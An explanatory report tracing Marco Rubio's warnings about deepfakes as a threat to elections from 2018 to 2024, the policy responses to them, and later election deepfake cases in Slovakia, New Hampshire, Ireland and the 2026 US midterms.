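# Marco Rubio's early warnings about deepfakes as a national security threat

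## What Rubio warned of in 2018

Marco Rubio, US Secretary of State since January 2025, began to warn publicly about deepfakes in 2018, when he was a Republican senator from Florida. A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Rubio mainly feared that a foreign government would release one just before an American election, too late for anyone to disprove it.

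Rubio had sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2016 and sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's spy agencies. In 2018 the committee was still dealing with Russia's campaign around the 2016 election. Warner and Rubio (2018), in *As Trump meets Putin, we'll spotlight and resist Russian aggression*, listed the campaign's parts: email hacks and leaks, open propaganda, covert disinformation on social media, and the targeting of election infrastructure. Attempts to tamper with voter rolls, voting systems or the reporting of results are election interference. Election influence is meant to change what voters think, and would include a deepfake of a candidate as well as leaks and propaganda.

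The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces pasted in. By early 2018 a free program, FakeApp, let amateurs make such videos at home. This kind of software is trained on hundreds of pictures of two people. One part learns to reduce any face to a compact code for expression and angle, and another learns to redraw one particular person from that code. When the second part is given the code from each frame of an actor's face, it draws the target's face with the actor's expressions. The voice had to be produced separately. In the best-known political example, a BuzzFeed video of Barack Obama from April 2018, the comedian Jordan Peele supplied it. The Hill's *Lawmakers worry about rise of fake video technology* (2018) noted that video and audio good enough to fool people together were still difficult to produce.

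### The question to William Evanina, 15 May

Rubio first raised deepfakes at a confirmation hearing. President Trump had nominated William Evanina to direct the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which helps the rest of government and private industry guard against foreign spies. Evanina had already run the centre for four years, but Congress had since decided that the post needed Senate approval. Rubio began with Chinese telecoms companies, then asked whether Evanina was familiar with the term "deep fakes", and Evanina said he was not.

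Rubio then defined it. In the official transcript, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of William R. Evanina* (2018), a deep fake is "the ability to manipulate sound, images, or video" so that a person appears to have done something they did not do. Machine learning and facial mapping software, he said, had made it "easy and cheap" to put someone's face into a video. His definition includes sound, though every example he went on to give was a video. A foreign intelligence agency, he suggested, could fake

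- an American politician using a racial epithet or taking a bribe;
- a US soldier massacring civilians overseas;
- a US official admitting to a secret plan of the kind conspiracy theorists imagine;
- a prominent official discussing an impending disaster, so as to cause panic.

Only the first of these videos is obviously about elections, but Rubio asked the committee to imagine any of them appearing on the eve of a vote or a few days before a major policy decision. He called such fakes "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies". Experts could expose them only "after extensive analytical analysis", he said, "and by then the election is over". He asked whether anyone in the US government was working on the problem.

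Evanina said yes. He said the whole intelligence community and federal law enforcement were working to understand "the complexities and capabilities of our adversaries" and to predict what the country might face in the elections of 2018 and 2020. His answer was about adversaries in general and mentioned no programme, agency or finding that dealt with fake video, though he may have known the technique under another name. Later in the hearing, Senator Angus King of Maine warned that a politician trying to rebut such a fake on social media would be "chasing smoke". Evanina then described deepfakes as an opportunity for more training and for partnership with the social media companies, which sounds like work that had not yet started.

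Press accounts of the exchange differ from the transcript. Courthouse News' *Rubio Concerns Over Nefarious Use of Tech Dominate Hearing* reports that Rubio was dissatisfied with Evanina's answer and responded with remarks about FakeApp and Reddit. In the transcript, Rubio mentions neither, and the chairman calls on the next senator after Evanina's answer without Rubio speaking again.

Rubio still seems to have been dissatisfied. Later that month, in an interview for the Washington Free Beacon's *Artificial Intelligence to Weaponize Fake Videos*, he said that awareness of deepfakes in the intelligence agencies was mainly at lower levels, among specialists in foreign disinformation, and that "there's not a lot of work going on". He had started his own staff inquiry. Evanina could have given a better answer by citing the work of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's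 research arm. According to the Associated Press' *Fears Grow Over Deceptive 'Deepfake' Videos Made To Sway Elections*, DARPA was about two years into a four-year programme to detect fake images and video.

Rubio described to the Free Beacon an attack that would release ten real hacked emails to win credibility, and then one deepfake. This is more plausible than a deepfake released on its own, because it adds a single forgery to a method Russia had already used in 2016. He gave the Associated Press a precedent from 2009, when the US embassy in Moscow complained to the Russian foreign ministry about a sex video that it said someone had faked to ruin an American diplomat. The ambassador at the time blamed the Russian government. The case is decent evidence that Russia was willing to use fake video, and it also shows that this kind of smear did not require AI.

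### The Atlantic Council, 16 July

Two months after the hearing, Rubio spoke at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute in Washington, about the Kremlin's interference in elections around the world. He appeared with Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who was the committee's vice chairman. Earlier that day, after meeting Vladimir Putin in Helsinki, Trump had said he saw no reason why Russia would have been behind the interference in the 2016 election, and both senators spent much of the event contradicting him.

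In brief remarks on deepfakes, reported in FCW's *Rubio warns on 'deep fakes' in disinformation campaigns*, Rubio asked the audience to imagine a video appearing on the eve of an election that showed him or Warner saying something they had never said. "By the time I prove that video is fake," he said, "it's too late." People were already making such videos for fun with off-the-shelf software, and he asked the audience to "imagine it in the hands of a nation state".

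The point about time is probably the strongest idea in any of his 2018 statements, because it lowers the standard a forger has to meet. A fake meant to sway a vote only has to survive until the polls close, while one meant to deceive a court has to survive expert examination. The Associated Press mentioned unnatural blinking as a common flaw in the deepfakes of that summer. An analyst could have used that flaw to expose a fake, but a report published the day after the election would be of little help. Better detection is therefore only part of a defence. It also has to be quick, and the people who saw the video have to hear the result and believe it.

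In the Atlantic Council's *Senators Rubio and Warner Push Back on Trump's Press Conference with Putin*, Rubio argues that Russia's aim in 2016 was "to sow permanent instability", not to elect Trump. Warner, sitting next to him, said that Russia had released the Democrats' stolen material to help Trump and hurt Hillary Clinton. On Warner's reading of the motive, a deepfake succeeds when it moves votes toward the favoured candidate, but on Rubio's it can succeed without changing the winner, as long as enough people end up distrusting the result.

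### The Heritage Foundation, 19 July

Rubio gave the fullest version of his warning three days later, in a keynote at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In its best-known passage, he compared deepfakes with military hardware. *'Deep Fake' Technology Is a Threat to National Security* (del Guidice, 2018) quotes him as saying that a country wishing to threaten the United States once needed ten aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Now, he said, access to the internet, the banking system and the electrical grid was enough, and increasingly so was the ability to make "a very realistic fake video".

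The comparison with aircraft carriers makes more sense as a claim about access than about destructive power. On destructive power it is absurd, and Rubio conceded that the whole subject sounded "hyperbolic". But very few governments can afford ten carriers, while anybody could download FakeApp. The easier a tool is to get, though, the less reason it gives to fear states in particular. A state would add the rest of the operation, such as stolen emails, a network of accounts to spread the video, and some patience about when to release it.

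Rubio also predicted what journalists would do if they received a damaging video of a senator shortly before a vote. "I think the likely outcome would be that they run the video," he said, in remarks carried in WDBO's *Rubio*. They would add a line at the end saying that the senator denied it was him, but he expected most viewers to believe the video anyway. He blamed political coverage, which he said was driven by conflict, and a public ready to believe the worst.

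Rubio said of Russia, "They are the likeliest culprit, but it could be anybody." He also made clear that deepfakes had not yet been used this way. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that Russia had used Twitter bots and other measures in 2016, "but they didn't use this".

Rubio's gravest warning was about deepfakes combined with hacking. Townhall's *Sen. Marco Rubio Warns Of The Dangers Of 'Deep Fakes'* reports his scenario, in which someone hacks the electoral system and changes votes and registrations, so that much of the population doubts the count. Someone also releases a fake video that flips enough votes to cost a candidate the election. "You put all that together", Rubio said, and the result is a threat to the republic and "a constitutional crisis". He did not say that a deepfake alone would cause one.

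Rubio offered only modest remedies and said he did not have all the answers. He wanted to make people aware of the threat, above all producers, editors and political figures, and to start a discussion of how to protect the country without giving up free speech and privacy. In May he had told the Free Beacon that the press should be "highly suspicious" of outrageous videos, and that he could not say what the solution was. At the Atlantic Council he had promoted his DETER Act, a bill to trigger sanctions on a foreign state when US intelligence finds that it has interfered in an election, but the bill did not specifically address fake video. Gulf News' *Doctored videos could send fake news crisis into overdrive* reported at the end of July that Rubio had yet to offer any concrete policy proposal on deepfakes. Warner had just published one, which suggested changing federal law so that social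 media platforms would be liable under state law if they failed to take down deepfakes that a court had found defamatory.

### The warning as separate claims

Rubio mixed descriptions of the present with predictions, often in one sentence. At Heritage he said that the capability "exists now" and the willingness "exists now", and that "all that is missing is the execution". Anyone checking his claims has to separate the descriptions from the predictions.

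| Claim | How Rubio put it in 2018 | Statement about 2018, or prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The tools are cheap and available | "Easy and cheap", and widely available on the internet | Statement about 2018 |
| A foreign state will use them | A threat that "will be posed in my view"; Russia likeliest | Prediction, resting on a statement that the willingness already existed |
| The fake will come on the eve of a vote | "Imagine" a video the night before, or two days before | Prediction, in the form of a scenario |
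| Proof of fakery will come too late | Exposure takes long analysis, "and by then the election is over" | Prediction, resting on the detection methods of 2018 |
| The media will spread it | Newsrooms will probably run it with a denial at the end | Prediction |
| Partisans will believe it | People will accept what fits a "preconceived bias" | Statement about the public in 2018, carried forward |
| It could change a result | It "could influence the outcome of your race" | Prediction of a possibility |
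| It could help cause a constitutional crisis | Only in combination with tampering in the electoral system | Prediction of a possibility |

The first claim was largely right when he made it, though the quality of fakes was limited. Free software could swap a face, but a convincing political speech still needed a good impressionist or experimental voice software, and FCW noted that a careful observer could often spot the manipulation. People were also already using the word "deepfake" loosely. Swink and Qualls (2018), in *'Deep Fake' Videos Could Change Outcome of Electoral Races*, reported that a deepfake had already affected elections in Moldova, but the video, as described, could have been made without AI. It was a news segment under Al Jazeera's name, with Romanian subtitles about a mayoral candidate's supposed plan to lease an island to the United Arab Emirates.

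Rubio's predictions are harder to check because he set no dates, though others did. Warner told CBS in March that manipulated video would be the new reality "surely by 2020", and perhaps in 2018. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Dartmouth College, told the Associated Press that he expected to see it in the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election. Bobby Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Swink and Qualls that he "wouldn't look for it in 2018" but would in 2020. An election without manipulated video could prove any of those forecasts wrong. Rubio's can't be tested that way, and a statement that something "could" change a result is even harder to refute.

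Rubio's election-eve scenario also required several things to happen together. A state would have to make a convincing deepfake, release it late, avoid quick exposure and reach a large audience, and enough voters would have to change their minds to decide a close race. Each step was plausible in 2018, but the combination was much less likely than any single step, and Rubio never put a probability on it.

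### How early he was

Rubio told Evanina that he did not believe the topic had "ever been discussed before". He may have been right if he meant in that committee's hearings. In Congress as a whole, he was early but not the first to raise it.

The Hill published a round-up of lawmakers' concerns about deepfakes on 19 February, almost three months before the Evanina hearing. Representative Adriano Espaillat of New York was concerned that foreign governments would use counterfeit audio and video to manipulate the American public, which is also the core of Rubio's warning. Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee with Rubio, expected such fictions to spread until they nearly drowned out the facts. Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed that DARPA design a secure internet protocol to authenticate what people see and hear. Warner, who in February was talking mostly about children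 and trust online, was talking about elections by 12 March, when he called face-swapping "a homerun for anyone who wants to interfere in a political process" in CBS This Morning's *Expert warns of "terrifying" potential of digitally-altered video* (2018).

Rubio drew most on the work of two legal scholars. *Deepfakes*, an essay Chesney and Citron (2018) published on the national security site Lawfare on 21 February, defined the term as digital manipulation of "sound, images, or video" that makes it "appear that a person did something". It described machine-learning algorithms combined with facial-mapping software, and called fabrication "cheap and easy". Rubio's definition and examples in May follow the essay's almost phrase by phrase. Its list of "terrifying possibilities" includes officials taking bribes and uttering racial epithets, soldiers murdering civilians in a war zone, US officials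 "admitting" a plan for some outrage overseas, emergency officials announcing an imminent missile strike, and a fake audio clip released on the eve of an election. The essay also describes mixing real hacked documents with forgeries, an idea it takes from a report by Harvard's Belfer Center. Rubio credited nobody at the hearing, but the overlap is too close for coincidence, and he or his staff had very probably worked from the text. By July the connection was public. Chesney spoke at the Heritage event, whose title, as given on the Heritage Foundation's *Deep Fakes* (2018) page, is identical to that of the longer paper he and Citron were about to post.

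One of Chesney and Citron's main points is missing from Rubio's remarks at the hearing and from the press accounts of his two July appearances. The two scholars saw a second danger, that people who know about deepfakes will find it easier to dismiss real evidence. The benefit this gives a public figure with something to deny is known as the liar's dividend. Rubio warned about people believing too much, and his remedy was more public awareness, which Chesney and Citron thought might feed disbelief.

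Rubio's main contribution was to take an argument from a law blog and raise it on the record at a hearing, where he asked the official in charge of counterintelligence directly what the government was doing. Four months later, on 13 September, three House members, Democrats Adam Schiff and Stephanie Murphy and Republican Carlos Curbelo, wrote to Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked for more than Rubio had. According to *U.S. Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over the Threat of 'Deep Fakes'* (Vanian, 2018), they wanted the intelligence agencies to assess how foreign governments could use the technology and to identify technical measures that might detect or deter it.

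## What Rubio asked companies and the government to do, 2019 to 2024

Rubio had made no concrete proposal on deepfakes by the end of 2018, but in 2019 he asked social media companies to set rules for them. By 2024 he was asking which government official would tell voters that a video of a candidate was fake, and why the other candidate's supporters would believe that official.

### Letters to eleven companies, October 2019

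On 2 October 2019 Rubio and Warner wrote to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit, LinkedIn, Tumblr, Snapchat, Imgur, TikTok, Pinterest and Twitch. The letters were identical, according to The Hill's *Senators urge social media companies to take action against 'deepfake' videos*. The two senators wanted the industry to agree standards for sharing, removing and archiving synthetic media as soon as possible, because of foreign threats to the 2020 election. They also wanted each company to have a clear policy on authenticating media, labelling fakes and giving outside researchers access to them. Their seven questions, which appear in full in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019), come down to these:

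1. May users post intentionally misleading or fabricated media?
2. Can the company detect it, and how does it archive what it finds so as to recognise copies?
3. Will it open that archive to researchers and the public?
4. When someone reports that a recording of them is fake, how will the company judge the claim and notify other potential victims?
5. How will it tell users that it has removed or replaced a fake?
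6. How will it keep its algorithms from promoting a deepfake that attracts views?
7. What is its policy on wholly fabricated content, such as untrue articles posing as news?

The fourth question, about who judges a claim of fakery, became Rubio's main concern in 2024, though by then he was asking the government. Strangely, he and Warner did not ask how quickly a company would act, even though Rubio's best argument in 2018 was that a correction after the vote comes too late.

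In the letters, Rubio and Warner raised one concern that was missing from Rubio's earlier remarks. They wrote that it would have "a corrosive impact on our democracy" if the public could no longer trust recordings, which is close to Chesney and Citron's point about disbelief.

Adam Schiff, by then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, received the best-documented company replies of that year. He had written to Facebook, Google and Twitter that summer, after a doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spread online. The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video* quoted Twitter as saying it was "carefully investigating how to handle manipulated media". Bloomberg Government's *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos* reported that Facebook had engaged 50 outside experts and was considering whether to treat deepfakes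 differently from other false content. The replies date from 31 July, so the companies were already reviewing their rules two months before Rubio and Warner wrote.

Facebook changed its policy three months after the letters. Bickert (2020), in *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, described the new policy as a stronger one on misleading videos that the company had identified as deepfakes. Newcomb (2020) noted that the ban covered only some deepfakes and that Facebook was trying to show regulators it was acting before the presidential election. AP's *Facebook bans deepfakes in fight against online manipulation* (2020) found "plenty of loopholes" in it. The letters probably added to the pressure on Facebook, but crediting them with the ban would overstate their influence. Twitter also had a policy on manipulated media by October 2020, when Warner wrote to the company again, this time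 without Rubio. He complained that such media had still reached millions of users with little response (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2020).

### The law of December 2019

Congress passed its first deepfake legislation that December as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on the 20th. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), one provision authorised up to $5 million in prizes for technology that detects deepfakes automatically. Another ordered the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to report within six months on how foreign governments, especially China and Russia, were using or could use deepfakes.

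The report also had to identify which intelligence offices had, or should have, lead responsibility for responding to deepfakes, and how quickly those offices could tell whether something was fake. Rubio was still publicly asking who was in charge of the response more than four years later.

The law also requires the director to notify the intelligence committees of Congress when a foreign entity tries to use a deepfake against an American election. The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* requires this only after the director determines that the campaign can be attributed to a foreign government, entity or individual. The provision therefore does not cover a convincing fake of unknown origin, and it does not require anyone to tell voters. Congress also repealed the requirement for annual updates to the report in December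 2022.

Rubio seems to have had little to do with either provision. The report requirement came from Stephanie Murphy, one of the three House members who had written to Dan Coats in 2018, and Yvette Clarke of New York. Murphy had drafted a version by July 2018, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115–80* (2018). The House agreed to the later text on 16 July 2019, according to its *House Amendment 578 to House Bill 3494* (2019). In her floor speech, Murphy asked colleagues to imagine, among other things, an audio recording in which a Secretary of State seemed to say something inflammatory about an ally. The prize was already in the House bill when it was introduced, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

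The deepfake provisions in the final intelligence bill came from the House. Rubio's committee wrote a separate Senate version, and the section-by-section analysis in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019) includes no section on deepfakes. Rubio was also not among the eight senators who introduced the Deepfake Report Act that July (U.S. Senate, 2019). He may have helped behind the scenes when the two chambers settled the final intelligence bill.

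### Rubio's case against regulation, 2023

In late May 2023 Rubio published an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *America isn't ready for the era of AI national security threats*. It begins with a deepfake in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to announce his country's surrender. Viewers and moderators had quickly labelled it as false, but Rubio warned that "it won't always be that easy". His new examples included fake footage of the White House announcing a military draft. He listed the Chinese Communist Party first among the likely attackers, whereas in 2018 he had named Russia.

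Rubio gave two reasons why the country was not ready. The first was that few people in government understood the technology, which was advancing faster than officials could follow. The second was that even if officials caught up, American institutions "would not be up to the task of effective regulation." He wrote that Democrats had falsely claimed collusion between Trump and Russia, and that in 2020 the media had colluded with former intelligence officials to silence a damaging story about the Biden family. He accused "partisan Democrats" of labeling opinions they disliked as misinformation or disinformation to "censor and suppress" them.

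The second reason creates a problem for his warning. If a foreign state releases a fake just before an election, someone with authority has to call it false, but Rubio was now telling readers to suspect political motives when officials did that. He proposed working with technology companies, making the free world "more resilient" to foreign influence and putting the country's long-term interests above party politics, but none of these would establish whether a particular video was real.

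He was a little more specific that September in The Washington Times (2023), where he opposed comprehensive AI regulation for the time being. He argued that Congress did not understand the subject and would probably protect large companies or hold back American ones. But he was open to "perhaps mandating disclosures of AI-generated content". A labelling rule would help against careless or commercial fakes, but much less against those made by a foreign intelligence service, which has a strong incentive to leave the label off.

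In November 2023, Rubio released a video advertisement that reused the aircraft-carrier passage from his Heritage speech. Molina (2023), in *Rubio Warns That 'Deepfake is Dangerous'*, reported that Rubio's caption called on people to "be able to recognize fact or fiction", which leaves viewers to detect deepfakes themselves.

### The hearing of 15 May 2024

Six years to the day after he questioned Evanina, Rubio took part in a hearing on foreign threats to the 2024 election. He was now the committee's vice chairman, and Warner was its chairman. The main witness was Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, who appeared with Jen Easterly, head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Larissa Knapp of the FBI.

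In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025), Rubio expected to hear plenty about what AI could do, but said he hoped to learn who would respond. He noted that when a hurricane approaches, the National Hurricane Center puts meteorologists on the air, and Republicans and Democrats alike take precautions. He said, "If something like that were headed towards our election ..."

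Rubio then gave a version of his election-eve scenario in which a convincing fake appears 72 hours before election day, showing a candidate for Congress making a racist comment or doing something horrifying. He asked who would tell the public it was fake, and how the government would protect that person's credibility.

The second question is harder because, unlike a hurricane warning, a warning about a fake video nearly always helps one candidate, the one in the video. Few voters can check the warning for themselves, whereas everyone can see within days whether a hurricane forecast was right. Rubio said that whoever issued the warning, the other side would accuse them of interfering in the election.

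### The laptop letter

His evidence was a public letter that 51 former intelligence officials signed in October 2020 about emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. In Rubio's account, the officials said the affair had "all the hallmarks" of Russian disinformation, social media companies then stopped people posting articles about the emails, and nearly all the press ignored the story. He said that "we now know" it was not Russian disinformation, and that part of the country has believed ever since that the intelligence agencies interfered.

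Some of this is unfair to the signatories. When Senator James Risch of Idaho pressed Haines about the letter later in the hearing, she recalled them saying that their experience made them "deeply suspicious", which is weaker than a finding. They had also written that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Twitter blocked links to the story on 14 October 2020, five days before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused the first restrictions.

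Rubio's conclusion still holds after these corrections. The signatories had left government, but people took the letter as the view of the intelligence agencies, and the suspicion expressed in it turned out to be wrong. Anyone who remembers that has a reason to doubt the next warning. But Rubio had added to that doubt himself with his talk of collusion in the 2023 op-ed.

### The exercise in the Situation Room

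Rubio based his questions to Haines on a February 2024 CNN story, Lyngaas's *Biden officials confront limits of federal response*. It described an exercise in the White House Situation Room the previous December, in which the deputy heads of the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security had to respond to a hypothetical AI video, made by Chinese operatives, of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. They spent nearly an hour on it and struggled in part with whether to notify the public if they were not sure that China was responsible. They decided to let state election officials lead any public response, and nobody volunteered their own agency to tell the country.

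Haines replied that she had not been at the exercise but understood that this was "not actually an accurate representation" of the discussion. She did not say which part was wrong, and her own account of the procedure was quite similar to CNN's. Lyngaas had four sources familiar with the meeting, and CNN (2024) repeated on the day of the hearing that officials had "wrestled with" how to respond. Haines's objection was second-hand and gives little reason to doubt the story.

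Rubio asked Haines to suppose that a fake audio recording of him promising to rig the election appeared a week before the vote. He asked whether anyone would notify him or say publicly that it was false. Haines said there would "absolutely" be a statement. She cited one from that morning, in which the CIA had denounced a fake video promoted by the Russian group Storm-1516. When Rubio asked which official would stand before the American people, she said, "I could be the person". He pointed out that "could" did not settle the question. Haines explained that a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to speak first. Rubio asked who would decide that, and she answered, "That's through, for example, the notification framework."

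Rubio had wanted Haines to name a person, but she described a procedure. Warner then called on the next senator. Haines's answer was vague enough that Risch told her a few minutes later that she had already accepted the responsibility.

### How the notification framework worked

Under the notification framework, an interagency group decided whether to tell the target of a foreign influence operation, and sometimes the public, about it. Most notifications stayed private. According to Lyngaas, the policy was created after the 2016 election and barred partisan politics from the decision, and officials were asked to consider whether publicity would weaken the operation or just spread its message.

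Haines said the agencies also had a group of specialists who checked suspect media with DARPA's detection tools, and that state and local officials could request help through the FBI. In principle, then, the government could identify a fake video and had a way to decide what to do about it.

The framework's obvious weakness was that it was slow. Angus King called it "a bureaucratic nightmare" and said that a notification in February was useless after a November election. Haines told him that the group could speed up a decision to take no more than 48 hours. In Rubio's scenario, that leaves one day for the announcement to reach voters, many of whom would already have voted.

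A second weakness was that the framework relied on attribution, because it dealt with foreign operations. Rubio thought officials should say at once that a video was fake and work out later whether it came from a foreign state or "some guy in a basement". Lyngaas reported that officials were more reluctant to speak publicly if an American might be involved, for fear of seeming to influence the election or restrict speech. Knapp told the committee that attribution takes time, and how much varies by case.

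### King's alternative

King thought the government should not judge whether content was true. "I don't want the U.S. government to be the truth police," he said. When the agencies knew that something came from a foreign source, he wanted them to disclose the source immediately, whether the content was true or false, and let people weigh it. He compared this to a town meeting in Maine, where people judge a speaker partly by who they are and nobody may speak with a bag over their head.

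King's rule is a good one for propaganda, where the truth is often a matter of opinion, but it fits Rubio's scenario badly. The public would have to wait for attribution, which usually takes longer than showing that a video is fake. If the forger turned out to be American, the government would have nothing to announce. King's worry about truth police is also weaker here. Whether a candidate's policy would ruin the economy is a political argument, but experts can often answer the narrow question of whether she said certain words on camera.

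In his closing remarks, Rubio came close to dividing the problem this way himself. He called a fake video the "more obvious" case, in which someone should say it is fake even without knowing who made it. He thought it harder to deal with foreign accounts that amplify what Americans already believe, since a person who has held a view for 15 years doesn't become a Russian agent when Russia repeats it. In that case, he said, officials could at most explain what foreign countries were doing and let people judge, which is roughly King's position.

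Easterly favoured having local officials speak to voters. She described how New Hampshire's attorney general and secretary of state had quickly told voters to ignore a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, and how Arizona's secretary of state was rehearsing with deepfakes of himself. State officials can be more credible than the federal government, but they may depend on it for evidence. Rubio had already complained that they could only repeat what the FBI or Haines's office told them.

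Warner still wanted more from the companies. In Munich that February, twenty of them had signed an accord on AI in elections, but he said he saw no common watermarking standard emerging from it. By his account, the industry-wide standards he and Rubio had asked for in 2019 still didn't exist.

Rubio admitted that he had no easy answer about the process, and he did not propose an office or person for the job. Warner called for a "pre-assigned process" for the last weeks of a campaign. His model was October 2020, when, as he remembered it, the heads of several agencies together exposed Iranian emails that threatened American voters. A joint announcement is harder to dismiss as one official's opinion. But those officials all served under a president running for re-election, so this approach would not have fully answered Rubio's question about credibility.

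## What deepfakes have done in elections since the warning

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. Since 2023, however, several fakes have come close to Rubio's election-eve scenario. These five are the nearest matches:

| Case | Maker | Before the vote | Time to exposure | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, September 2023: fake audio of a party leader | Unknown | 2 days | Quick, but during a legal media silence | Target lost; effect unproven |
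| New Hampshire, January 2024: robocall in Joe Biden's voice | American political consultant | 2 days | About a day | None known; Biden won |
| Pennsylvania, October 2024: staged video of torn-up Trump ballots | Russia | 12 days | Hours | None known |
| Ireland, October 2025: fake news bulletin of a candidate withdrawing | Unknown | 2 to 3 days | Hours | None known; target won easily |
| Texas, October 2026: fake accuser of a Senate candidate | Russia, according to researchers | 14 days | About a day | None known; target won by 12 points |

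Russia is the only state known to have made any of these deepfakes. Rubio had imagined a video that faked a candidate's words, but neither of Russia's two videos did that.

### 2018 and 2020

Forecasters who expected manipulated video to matter by 2020 were right about the kind of attack but expected it too early. No foreign deepfake of a candidate is known to have played a part in the 2018 or 2020 election. *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), the US intelligence agencies' declassified assessment, concluded that Vladimir Putin had authorised a campaign to damage Biden and help Trump. The campaign mainly fed Americans allegations about Biden and Ukraine through intermediaries. One intermediary, the Ukrainian legislator Andriy Derkach, released edited recordings of Biden's real phone calls with a former Ukrainian president. The agencies saw no sign that any foreign state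 had tried to alter votes or the count.

Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, said the agencies had assessed that China did not try to change the 2020 election result, mainly because it feared the blowback if caught. A deepfake may cost almost nothing to make, but a government that gets caught can face serious consequences. Rubio's comparison with aircraft carriers covers only the cost of making one, although his DETER Act was an attempt to increase the consequences.

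### Slovakia and New Hampshire

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. According to Haines, people quickly showed that the recording was fake, but news organisations and officials struggled to get the correction out because Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary for 48 hours before the polls open. This is good evidence for Rubio's point about time, since exposing the fake quickly was of limited use when few people could hear about it.

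The Slovak recording is much weaker evidence that a deepfake can decide an election. Šimečka's party won about 18% of the vote and the winner, Robert Fico's Smer, about 23%, though Haines said the target lost "in a very close election" and some press accounts called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Late polls had shown a tighter race, but polls can be wrong for many reasons. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that nobody had demonstrated the effect, and that the story distracted from older causes, such as Slovaks' distrust of institutions and disinformation spread by their own politicians. The recording may have moved some votes, but nobody can say how many.

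On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general said the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted to arranging the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. He had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden still won the primary, on write-in votes. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

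Rubio was right that such fakes would be cheap and easy to make. But he had warned mostly about foreign intelligence services, and this fake came from a consultant who targeted a member of his own party.

### The Russian videos of 2024

According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 stages fake videos with actors and spreads them through influencers with large followings. Its videos in 2024 used AI to varying degrees. In one, an actress playing a victim accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. Another, which required only a pair of hands and printed paper, seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots for Trump. County officials called it fake the same day, and federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day.

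The videos that accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of abuse are harder to classify because they may be both staged and deepfakes. In the best known, the speaker used the name of a real former pupil at the school where Walz had taught, who said he was not the man in the video. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a hallmark of Storm-1516 is filming real actors and then using AI to swap their faces.

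A fake witness may also be more effective than the fake confession Rubio had in mind. A senator shown taking a bribe can say where he was that day, and experts can compare the face with thousands of hours of real footage. But if a stranger in a video accuses him of something that happened 20 years ago, reporters have to find the stranger. Proving that the stranger's face is fake only discredits that witness, so some viewers may still suspect the accusation is true.

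### Europe in 2025 and 2026

The closest match to Rubio's scenario so far occurred in Ireland. In the last days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook video made to look like a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Connolly denounced it, Meta took it down within hours, and she won with about 63% of the vote. She had been well ahead in the polls, so her victory is weak evidence of how the same video would affect a close race.

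Russia's operations have become routine. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 has been accused of interfering in elections in Germany, Hungary, France and other countries. Linvill told NPR that the Russians had used the same tactics in half a dozen European countries in six months. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that the Russians had used AI-generated audio and impersonated politicians, celebrities and news outlets. Deepfakes of candidates make up only some of this material.

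### The US midterms of November 2026: the foreign campaign

By September 2026 US intelligence had detected new Russian operations that included AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. That month Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of deepfakes in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. A network called Matryoshka was posting them under the logos of real news outlets.

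In late October, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described a classified report on the Russian campaign. According to Meduza, Moscow was using AI to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections as a whole. Both men are Democrats and the public can't read the report, but independent researchers had found much the same thing.

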